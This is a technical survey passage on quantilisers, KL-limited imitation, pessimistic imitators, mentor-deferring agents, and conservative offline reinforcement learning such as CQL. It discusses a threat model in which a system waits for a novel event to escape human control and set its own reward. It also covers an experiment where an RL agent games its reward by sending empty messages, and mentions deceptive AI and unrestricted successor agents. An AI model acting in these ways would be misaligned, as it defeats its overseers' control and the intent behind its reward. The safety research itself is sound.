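Little later work appears to exist on quantilising over many steps, but Kosoy has since sketched a design that works in short rounds. In each round, the system quantilises over the actions its user might take and scores them by the user's end-of-round estimate of the chance of eventual success. If the user's normal behaviour would corrupt that estimate with probability ε, the system corrupts it with probability at most ε/q.

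In chess, each round would lead to a position the user considers good but would have needed luck to reach. Over a whole game, the system would play much better than the user, though worse than an unrestricted chess program.

A commenter objected that a system with better foresight than its user could steer towards a distant goal through many small departures, none of them unusual in itself. Kosoy replied that the system never optimises for a distant goal, only for the user's estimate at the end of the current round. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that much then depends on those estimates. The risk also adds up over rounds. The chance of corruption over n rounds is at most n · ε/q, and this bound holds only if ε stays as low in the unfamiliar positions the system reaches as it was in the user's ordinary ones.

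*When to use quantilization*, a forum post that sets out the theory behind Carey's experiments, is doubtful about using quantilisation for long and open-ended tasks. The actions of a fully autonomous system could have enormous hidden effects in either direction, and only exact imitation would then have a guarantee. For narrower tasks, the post argues that quantilising makes sense if Carey's conditions on demonstrations and hidden benefits hold, a modest improvement on human performance is enough, and the proxy rises steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. It leaves the question of whether any important task meets all these conditions to experiments.

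## Where does the base distribution come from, and can it be trusted?

Any restriction that keeps a system close to a base distribution γ relies on γ in two ways. Serious harm must be rare under γ, because a q-quantiliser can make any harm up to 1/q times as common. γ must also give enough probability to actions that are worth selecting. In MIRI's example, a quantiliser designed to cure cancer is unlikely to reduce cancer rates by spreading some other fatal disease, but only if that plan has very low probability under γ.

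Most proposals take the base distribution γ from human behaviour, but a very accurate model of one person may leave a quantiliser nothing to choose between. If an employee would send the same reply 99.9 per cent of the time, a 0.1-quantiliser could send a different one at most 1 per cent of the time. One suggestion is to predict what the person would do under slightly different circumstances, such as in a colder room or with the options in another order, and to mix the predictions. This adds actions the person might easily have taken, though it can make some decisions worse, such as whether to wear a jacket.

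### How hidden costs relate to high scores

Armstrong analysed how an action's score may relate to its hidden cost, which is how far the proxy overrates it. In the favourable case, most actions have modest scores and low costs, a smaller group has higher scores and low costs, and a very rare group has the highest scores and enormous costs. A quantiliser works well if its slice consists mainly of the middle group. If q is too large, the slice fills with mediocre actions, and if q is too small, only the costly ones remain.

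In the unfavourable case there is no middle group, so every high-scoring action is harmful. Armstrong attributes this failure to the proxy, since any method that selects for such a proxy will do badly.

Suppose ordinary actions score 2 and skilled actions score 8, and neither causes hidden harm. One action in a thousand scores 10 but causes 100 units of hidden harm. The table shows the average true value.

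| Skilled actions under γ | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 2.50 | 3.00 | 7.02 | −1.8 |
| 0.9% | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.62 | −1.8 |
| None | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.08 | −7.2 |

In the middle row, skilled actions are nine times as common as costly ones, but imitation is still the best policy. Quantilising improves on imitation only if skilled actions make up more than about 1.5 per cent of γ.

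Armstrong also considered a version that chooses among actions scoring within some percentage of the highest score. It is less likely to admit mediocre actions but more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the example, the skilled actions fall within a margin of 25 per cent but not 10 per cent.

A designer could instead arrange the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan exists. Armstrong's example is a system that gets credit for at most one paperclip and has access to simple machinery for making one. If one safe plan works, many similar plans probably do too. But people have to judge correctly that such a plan exists, which is much easier for a paperclip than for something nobody knows how to make.

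### Butterfly effects

Taylor raised the problem of butterfly effects, where ordinary actions have large and complicated consequences later. These could produce large hidden harms and benefits that balance out in human behaviour but may not after selection.

The balance holds if the hidden effects are unrelated to the score, but even a tiny correlation can upset it. Suppose the score measures an action's immediate value exactly and has a standard deviation of 1, while the long-run effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1,000. With normal distributions, a 0.1-quantiliser gains about 1.75 points of immediate value. If the long-run effects have a correlation of −0.01 with the score, it also loses about 17.5 points in the long run.

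A correlation of +0.01 would bring an equally large gain. To tell the two cases apart, the designer would need to measure the long-run effects of roughly 40,000 actions. Taylor's bound helps little here, since it allows a loss of about 4,000 points.

Taylor also described a "targeted-impact" quantiliser, which must have a low impact only within a domain the designer specifies. MIRI suggests that this could bring more of the benefits of maximising without a proportional increase in cost. Adam Jermyn, who wrote about quantilisers and language models in 2022, thought it led to the same algorithm as before and could not see where the improvement came from, though he suspected he had missed something.

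### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the person

Designers seldom know γ exactly, so they usually train an imitator on examples of trusted behaviour. A limit on KL divergence then keeps the system close to the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the system can still end up very far from the trusted behaviour.

KL divergence depends on which of the two distributions it is averaged over. Training an imitator reduces the divergence averaged over what the *person* does, so it hardly penalises the imitator for giving a small probability to something the person never does. Giving such an action a probability of one in 1,000 adds only about 0.001 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms) to the divergence.

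A system that always takes this action has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person. Even a perfect copy of the imitator has an infinite divergence from the person. The quantiliser's bound has the same weakness, because a 0.01-quantiliser built on this imitator could take the action 10 per cent of the time.

### How novel situations weaken the restriction

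Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that predicts a person's behaviour using Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, each written as a program. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes the person.

The proof shows that such an imitator cannot rule out reward-seeking behaviour in a new situation:

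1. Take an event E that is simple to describe and has never happened.
2. For each hypothesis about the person, construct a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, it predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible proxy.
3. The second program needs only a few more instructions, to recognise E, compute the proxy and search for a suitable policy. Its starting weight is therefore smaller by a fixed factor.
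4. Both hypotheses make identical predictions before E, so no amount of data from that period can favour one over the other.
5. When E happens, the imitator still gives a fixed share of its probability to the reward-seeking policy. This limits the policy's KL divergence from the imitator.

If the extra instructions took 20 bits, for example, the imitator would assign the policy a probability of at least about one in a million, and the divergence would be at most about 14 nats. This limit covers the system's whole future, however long it maximises the proxy. The person might never behave like this, but the imitator has no data on what the person does after E.

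More training data helps surprisingly little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The result matters most if nearly maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a system that would have to escape human control and set its own reward to get such reward permanently. It could wait for a simple unprecedented event and then switch to that strategy.

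Some other measures of closeness do worse than KL. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more common are those that maximise the proxy, even if the imitator is perfect. A density-ratio cap, which they do not analyse, would be stricter than KL here. If the imitator gave the dangerous policy a probability of one in a million, a system limited to 100 times the imitator's probability for any entire course of action could follow that policy with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

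### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent that played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. A separate model rated how positive each student reply was, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

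The agent also had to stay close to Mixtral. Developers usually apply a fixed KL penalty to each token, but the team found this hard to tune. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a stronger penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent got much less reward than the others.

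With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with silence, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Short exchanges left room for more rewards, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same strategy but could not always produce an empty reply. In both cases, the agent used much of its budget in the first few messages, and continuing the pattern then used little more of it.

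The team also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

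This inference is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often such conversations occur. The experiment shows that an agent can steer a predictive model towards a simple, unusual pattern with only a small increase in KL divergence. It doesn't test the theorem directly, since Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. They also acknowledge that it did not confirm one step of their argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they are optimal, since silence was simple for other reasons.

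When Cohen and colleagues made conversations longer but kept the total divergence budget the same, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per token is low, and they advise developers to look at the total divergence.

### Imitators that are too certain

An imitator can also fail by being too confident in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied simulated robots that learn from expert demonstrations. For each situation, a neural network predicted an average action and a variance. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the variance shrank towards zero even though the predictions were poor.

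The KL penalty grows with the squared distance from the predicted action, divided by the predicted variance. If the predicted standard deviation is ten times too small, that part of the penalty is 100 times too large. The penalty then pulls the robot towards bad actions and makes training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is more uncertain farther from the data, and the robots learned much better.

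Their remedy weakens the penalty in unfamiliar situations. That helps a robot learn a better action than the imitator's, but Cohen and colleagues want the restriction to hold in those situations. So a safe system needs both an imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately and a rule for what to do when the imitator is uncertain.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis gives it. The imitator ranks hypotheses by current weight and treats one as credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The resulting action probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

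For example, suppose three hypotheses about the firm's staff have weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and α is 0.05, so all three count.

| Reply | Hypothesis A (60%) | Hypothesis B (30%) | Hypothesis C (10%) | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 30% | 50% | 40% | 37% | 30% |
| Apology | 70% | 50% | 20% | 59% | 20% |
| Impossible promise | 0% | 0% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
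| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 50% |

The Bayesian imitator makes the impossible promise 4 per cent of the time because one hypothesis gives it a nonzero probability. The pessimistic imitator never makes it, because under another credible hypothesis staff never do.

The guarantee requires the true description of the person to be among the hypotheses. If α is less than δ times that description's starting weight, the description stays in the credible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The pessimistic imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the person, and it never does anything the person would never do. The same inequality would restore the quantiliser's cost bound, because if the quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely as the imitator to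 take an action, it is also at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take it.

The drawback is the human oversight this requires. A complicated person has a long description, which gets a tiny prior weight, so α must be tiny too. Many hypotheses then count as credible, and their predictions will often differ. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every action zero probability and can only ask for help.

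An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda limits how long this lasts. It shows that the sum, over all future steps, of the cubed chance of asking for help is finite. The chance must therefore become small overall, but perhaps slowly. A chance of 1/t^0.34 at step t would satisfy the theorem, and the system would still ask about 14,000 times in its first million steps. The theorem covers the imitator acting alone, but a system that optimises a proxy could move into less familiar situations where the hypotheses disagree more.

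Nobody knows how to build a good practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the credible hypotheses. However, they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the method to allow only moderately superhuman performance, because it rules out radically inhuman behaviour.

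### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses uncertainty about new situations to make the agent itself cautious. The agent has one or more trusted *mentors*, who can be people or AI policies, and hands control to them when it loses confidence, so it does not need an imitator.

The agent uses the same kind of universal prior as the Bayesian imitator, but to predict its environment instead of a person. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the designer makes the agent consider it possible for rewards to fall to −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

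If the agent assigns probability p to getting −L forever, its expected future reward (as a weighted average per step) is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It gives control to a mentor whenever this expectation is −1 or lower. With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

The agent never explores on its own, so it also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over at random times to show it strategies it would otherwise miss.

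#### The capability theorem

Ebtekar and Cohen prove in their first theorem that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The number of steps, out of the first T, at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The theorem requires that real rewards are never negative, that the true environment has some weight in the prior, and that the agent samples the mentor often enough.

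Mentors take over less and less often, but the decline can be slow. In the schedule used for the proof, the chance of starting a mentor period at step t is 1/t^(1/3), and the periods gradually get longer. If the agent discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million and about 26 per cent around step one billion. A practical system might use other settings.

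#### The safety theorem

The second theorem concerns simple events that have never happened. As in the argument against the Bayesian imitator, the proof pairs every model that fits the agent's experience with a slightly longer one, in which all rewards become −L once event E occurs. Past data cannot rule out the longer model if E has never happened, so when E is also simple, the agent's expected reward falls below the threshold.

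Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether E has occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

for some constant C, then the optimising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor does. If E is a catastrophe that no mentor would cause, the agent will not cause it either. The protection weakens each time E occurs, because the event becomes less novel.

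Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required for the guarantee. A larger L also makes the agent more dependent on its mentors, since the proven limit on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. That limit is about seven million handovers if L is 1,000, the discount is again 1 per cent per step and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe.

Ebtekar and Cohen also show that if the mentors are short programs, a large enough L prevents the agent from ever taking an action that no mentor would take. Human mentors have no short description, so the L required could be astronomically large.

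The agent is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may avoid a beneficial achievement that no mentor could produce. The guarantee requires mentors to behave safely even when they take over in a situation that the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without the same restriction, and a mentor who then takes control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

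### Language models as the base distribution

A language model trained to predict text provides a ready-made γ. Jermyn suggests giving the model a task and asking how probable each answer would be if a good person were attempting it. The designer could then draw several answers and select among them.

Such a model imitates the people who wrote its training text, not a trusted person, and what people write can differ from what they do. Jermyn points out that the model might imitate someone who merely thinks of themselves as good, because that person's writing also fits the description. Where the model predicts badly, γ also contains errors that none of the writers made. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment may be an example.

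Conditioning changes whose behaviour the model imitates. Asking for the work of an exceptionally capable biologist could produce better ideas, but also powerful inventions with unintended harms, such as technology that makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn worries more that, when q is small, the designer might select the work of an imagined biologist more capable than any living person, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

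Conditioning is a form of selection. If a description fits one in 1,000 of the model's outputs, conditioning on it can make an action up to 1,000 times as common. Applying a 0.1-quantiliser afterwards can multiply that by ten, for a total factor of up to 10,000 relative to the original model. The cost bound still holds relative to the conditioned distribution, but the designer needs separate evidence that this distribution is safe.

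A commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems with no generative model, not to make generative models safer. The commenter thought the trade-off between safety and selection matters less than whether the training distribution was safe, and suggested reducing the performance penalty by training a second model on the selected outputs.

Fine-tuning of this kind replaces γ with a new distribution. If the designer then quantilises the second model and trains a third on the results, the 1/q factors multiply. Three rounds with q = 0.1 can make an action up to 1,000 times as common as it was in the original model, even if each new model copies its training data perfectly.

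## How do conservative methods fare when learning from recorded behaviour?

A base distribution can also come from a log of what people or earlier systems did. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from such a log without new trials. It suits fields such as medicine and driving, where records are plentiful and experiments are expensive or dangerous. Researchers have tested several ways of keeping these policies close to the recorded behaviour.

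Each record contains a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. The system uses these records to learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will receive if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. This estimate is the proxy U, the actual total is the true value V, and the behaviour that produced the records is the base distribution γ. Most of this research assumes that the recorded rewards are correct, so the proxy's errors come only from learning.

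### How unfamiliar actions come to look best

The standard method, Q-learning, repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

target = reward + d · (highest Q in the next situation),

where d is a discount slightly below 1. The highest Q is taken over every possible action, including actions that the log never shows in that situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the estimates are entries in a table. An unrecorded action keeps its random starting value, and the maximum selects it if that value happens to be high. A neural network extrapolates from other actions instead, but the log still contains nothing to correct a bad guess.

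*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term *extrapolation error* for errors in the estimated values of actions missing from the data. Even if these estimates are not too high on average, taking the maximum tends to select ones that are, so the optimizer's curse applies at every step. An agent that can run trials will take the overrated action, get a lower reward than it expected and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't make this correction because it can't try the action.

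The error also spreads from step to step, because each target includes an estimate from the next situation. Suppose every situation offers ten actions, all worth zero, and learning adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each estimate. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54. With d = 0.99, each estimate includes the discounted overestimates from all later steps, and the average estimate settles at 0.99 · 1.54/0.01, or about 152.

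Fujimoto and his co-authors isolated the effect in Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same records, but only one agent chose the recorded actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, they gave an agent a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, because it overrated them, and failed to learn the task.

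### Allowing only actions like those recorded

Their remedy, *batch-constrained Q-learning*, takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains for that situation. They proved that this finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given situation always has the same result. The proof requires that every situation reached by a recorded action also appears in the log as a starting point, unless the task ends there. From any recorded situation, the policy does at least as well as the behaviour in the log.

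A system that learns from recorded behaviour can do better than that behaviour by joining parts of different recordings. If one recording goes from A through B to a poor result, and another goes from C through B to a good one, the system can learn to go from A through B to the good result, even though no recording shows that whole route.

Large tasks seldom repeat a situation exactly, so the practical version trains a generative model of the recorded actions. The system draws n actions from the model, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This is imitation when n = 1 and there is no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when n is very large and the adjustments are large. Without adjustments, it is best-of-n sampling with the learned estimate as the proxy, so in any given situation it makes no action more than n times as likely as the generative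 model does.

In the experiments, this was the only method that matched or beat the recorded behaviour in every task. For one log, the team replaced an expert's actions with random ones 30 per cent of the time and added noise to the rest. The method did much better than this noisy expert, while plain imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. Imitation still did best when the log contained only clean expert behaviour.

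However, an action can be in the log and still be poorly measured. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show how a rarely tried action can have the highest average reward by luck. Suppose a log covers a single choice among 21 actions, and each recorded reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One action is worth 1 and appears 100 times. The other 20 are worth 0 and appear once each. The good action's average reward is accurate to about 0.1, but the highest of the 20 single rewards is 1.87 on average. A system that picks the action with the highest average reward therefore picks a worthless one about 96 per cent of the time. Restricting the system to recorded actions does not help, because all 21 are in the log.

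### Lowering the estimates of unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the estimates of those the log rarely shows. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

α · (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared distance from the targets).

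The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If the estimates are entries in a table, setting the derivative to zero for each action gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (w − 1),

where w is the density ratio between the new policy and the log. Actions that the new policy takes more often than the log does get a lower estimate, and the others get a higher one.

Averaged over the new policy's actions, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence, so CQL is a form of chi-squared regularisation. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also identifies the gap between CQL's value and the true one as this divergence. In the example with 21 actions, each worthless action accounts for one record in 120. With α = 0.1, CQL lowers the estimated value of a policy that always takes the luckiest worthless action by 11.9 points, but lowers that of a policy that always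 takes the good action by only 0.02.

Kumar and his co-authors prove that if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the estimated value of the new policy is no higher than its true value. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high, because the penalty raises the estimates for common actions. An earlier version of the penalty, without the term for recorded actions, puts every estimate below the true value but underestimates by much more. The proofs cover tables and some simple function approximators, but not deep networks in general.

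A practical test of the bound compared predicted with actual values on three logs for Hopper. The table shows the average prediction minus the true value. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The methods in the last two columns train several networks and take the lowest of their estimates, which is a common safeguard.

| Log | CQL | CQL, earlier version | BEAR | Lowest of 20 networks | Lowest of 2 networks |
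|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 | 3.7 million |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 | 15 million |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 | 26 trillion |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the policy's value on all three logs. The networks' errors were evidently too correlated for the lowest estimate to reliably avoid overestimation.

The next table shows how well the policies performed, on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The unrestricted method is SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

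| Task and log | Imitation | Unrestricted | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 0.7 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 0.8 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

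The unrestricted method fails almost everywhere, even with expert data. CQL has the clearest advantage when the log mixes good and bad behaviour and in the mazes, where success requires joining parts of different recordings. With expert data alone, imitation does just as well. The paper describes the CQL variants as the only methods that improve on imitation in the robot-hand tasks, but imitation is clearly better in the pen task shown here.

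In Atari games, CQL's advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the available records, it scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, against 384 for the best alternative. With 10 per cent, it fell behind an alternative in two of the five games. In one of these, Asterix, its own score dropped from 592 to 156 with the extra data.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Jin et al. subtract a margin Γ from each estimate, based on how uncertain the estimate is. The margins must be wide enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the correct value. The system then chooses the action whose estimate is highest after the subtraction.

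The guarantee follows from the same argument as for a cautious score with a chi-squared penalty. For a single choice, the system loses at most twice the margin *of the best action*, once for the possible error in its estimate and once for the margin itself. Over many steps, it loses at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path.

In the example with 21 actions, let Γ be three standard errors, which is 0.3 for the good action and 3 for the others. All 21 estimates are within their margins at least 94 per cent of the time, and the loss is then at most 0.6. The system actually does much better than this bound, picking a worthless action only about once in 400 logs. If the log contained 1,000 rarely tried actions instead of 20, the same confidence would require about four standard errors.

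Here, as with the chi-squared penalty, the log needs to cover only the best policy well. Earlier theories usually required it to cover every action and situation reasonably well, which real logs seldom do. If the log covers the best policy well, and rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recordings, so four times as many recordings halve the loss. Jin et al. also prove that, in this linear setting, no method can do much better in the worst case.

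The margin helps keep the system from choosing actions that only look good by luck, but it also makes the system miss good actions that the log rarely shows. Suppose one of the 20 rare actions is really worth 2, twice as much as the familiar one. The system chooses it less than 5 per cent of the time with one recording, and more than 99 per cent of the time with 20. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this drawback as part of a design that avoids poorly recorded regions even where the true value might be high.

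The method also depends on reliable margins, which are easy to calculate for averages or linear models but hard for deep networks. Kumar and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates have generally not worked well in offline learning because they need to be very accurate, and their own tests of groups of networks support this.

### Excess caution and more recent work

CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the log, while an uncertainty margin depends on how many times the action appears. Suppose a log contains 1,000 expert recordings, and someone adds 9,000 recordings of random behaviour. The expert's actions are now about a tenth of the log, so w is about 10 for a policy that copies the expert, and CQL lowers its estimate by about 9α at each step. If 99,000 random recordings are added instead, the reduction is about 99α. In both cases the evidence about the expert's actions is as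 good as before, so a margin based on counts would not change.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL did worse in two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random data rose. Its remedy allows divergence from the recorded behaviour up to a set threshold, and a lower threshold makes the system more cautious. CQL can still do very well on a mixed log, as the Hopper result of 110.5 shows, so the size of the problem depends on the mixture and on α.

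Recent teaching texts still present CQL as a standard method. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, ranks it among the best-performing algorithms and says that normalising a network's internal features, or periodically resetting the network, might replace some of the usual penalties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that CQL implementations often fix α between 1 and 10 or adjust it during training. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats overestimation and accumulated errors from unfamiliar actions as problems to solve.

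Much of the later work tries to make CQL less pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026) write in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most of these attempts add an extra network or a model of the recorded behaviour, which brings new errors and more settings to tune. They also describe CQL as highly sensitive to α. Their method keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target. The target in ordinary Q-learning combines one recorded reward with an estimate of later rewards, while theirs also uses longer stretches of the recording. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight these longer stretches get.

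The result is the value of a mixed policy, which follows the recorded behaviour with probability λ at each step and the learned policy otherwise. In the earlier example with ten worthless actions, λ = 0.7 would reduce the average overestimate from 152 to about 46, because the maximum enters the target less often. A weaker penalty is then enough to correct the remaining overestimate.

Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour and has a smaller guaranteed loss than CQL. They report consistent gains over single-step methods on the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues used, and good results over a wide range of α. However, a large λ ties the estimates to the recorded behaviour, so poor behaviour in the log makes good actions look worse than they are.

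### Searching for new designs

Engineers and biologists face a similar problem when they try to design a better aircraft or protein using only a fixed set of past experiments. They can train a model to predict a design's score and then change the design to raise the prediction. Most possible inputs are not working designs, so the search easily finds one whose predicted score is wrongly high.

*Conservative objective models* apply CQL's idea to this problem. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model as follows:

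1. Take a recorded design and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest.
2. Train the model to predict a lower score for the resulting design and a higher one for recorded designs, while still fitting the recorded scores.
3. Repeat with other designs, so that the search keeps looking for new overestimates as the model changes.

Once the model is trained, the search starts from the best recorded design and takes the same number of steps as during training. It therefore stays in the region where training has already lowered overestimates. Trabucco and his co-authors prove, under several assumptions, that the model does not overestimate designs close to the recorded ones.

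If the penalty is too weak, the model still overrates bad designs, but if it is too strong, every change looks harmful and the search never moves beyond the recorded designs. The team set the penalty indirectly, by limiting how far the average prediction for altered designs could exceed the average for recorded ones. On a normalised scale, a limit of 0.5 worked for all the continuous tasks and 2.0 for all the discrete ones.

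The seven tasks included protein sequences, robot bodies, superconducting materials and the weights of a neural network. The method was best on four of them. Its gain over the best earlier method was useful but modest, at a factor of 1.16 overall and 1.3 in a task with very many dimensions.

The penalty does little to correct for noise in the recorded scores. If those scores are noisy, the best recorded design probably scored well partly by luck, and the search starts from that design. The penalty also raises predictions for recorded designs instead of shrinking them. It guards against errors far from the data, but the regressional shortfall among recorded designs remains.

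### When the recorded reward is itself wrong

More data reduces the errors that these methods target, but it does not help if the reward leaves out something the designer wants. Suppose a log contains a million records of a single choice, and one record in 1,000 uses a trick that earns undeserved reward, so the trick appears 1,000 times. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a system that subtracts three standard errors from each action's estimated reward would subtract only about 0.09 from the trick's, and could use the trick every time. A 0.1-quantiliser would use it in at most 1% of choices, however large the log. CQL also penalises changes from the logged frequency of each action, but its theory lets the penalty's weight, α, shrink as data accumulate, which weakens the protection.

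Carey tested quantilisers against this kind of error in Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. They beat the proxy maximisers in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where they had no theoretical guarantee.

Carey played all 901 runs of Mountain Car. He and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper runs over about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public collection of human play. The paper reports 3,835 Hopper runs in total, but the two players' counts, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735.

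The paper is inconsistent about q. The methods description gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The discussion of the results also mentions q = 0.01, so the figure probably lists the values Carey used. The discrepancy matters because the only clear win over imitation came at q = 0.01, which is outside the range in the methods description.

At q = 0.01, the Hopper quantiliser had about 38 runs to copy and the Mountain Car quantiliser had about nine. Hopper's proxy was also a better guide to the true score within the human data. Runs in which the robot leaned further forward tended to score higher, so selecting for lean gave the quantiliser better examples. A proxy maximiser could make the robot lean much further than any human player did and fall over, but a network that copied human runs had no examples of that to learn from.

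Carey also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm as the maximiser for each game. He chose a simple one for Mountain Car because a deep network got stuck even when it received the true reward. He trained the pinball maximiser on 50 million frames. Each quantiliser result combines five training runs.

In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy score rose as q fell, as it should when a system selects harder. In Video Pinball, the score showed no clear trend, so the trained networks probably did not reproduce the high-scoring games they were meant to copy. If they did not, the pinball result is little evidence for or against the guarantee for an exact quantiliser.

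A quantiliser that copies whole runs also wastes data, because it discards a run with a good start and a bad finish. Batch-constrained Q-learning and CQL can learn from the good start, but they do so by estimating the value of each step, which can introduce errors that a recorded total doesn't have.

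## What happens when language models are optimised against a reward model?

A developer can draw as many outputs as they like from a language model, so the model can serve as the base distribution γ, with a reward model as the proxy U. Developers commonly optimise against this proxy in two ways. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that it produces high-scoring outputs. Both methods usually raise the true value at first but can lower it if the developer optimises too hard.

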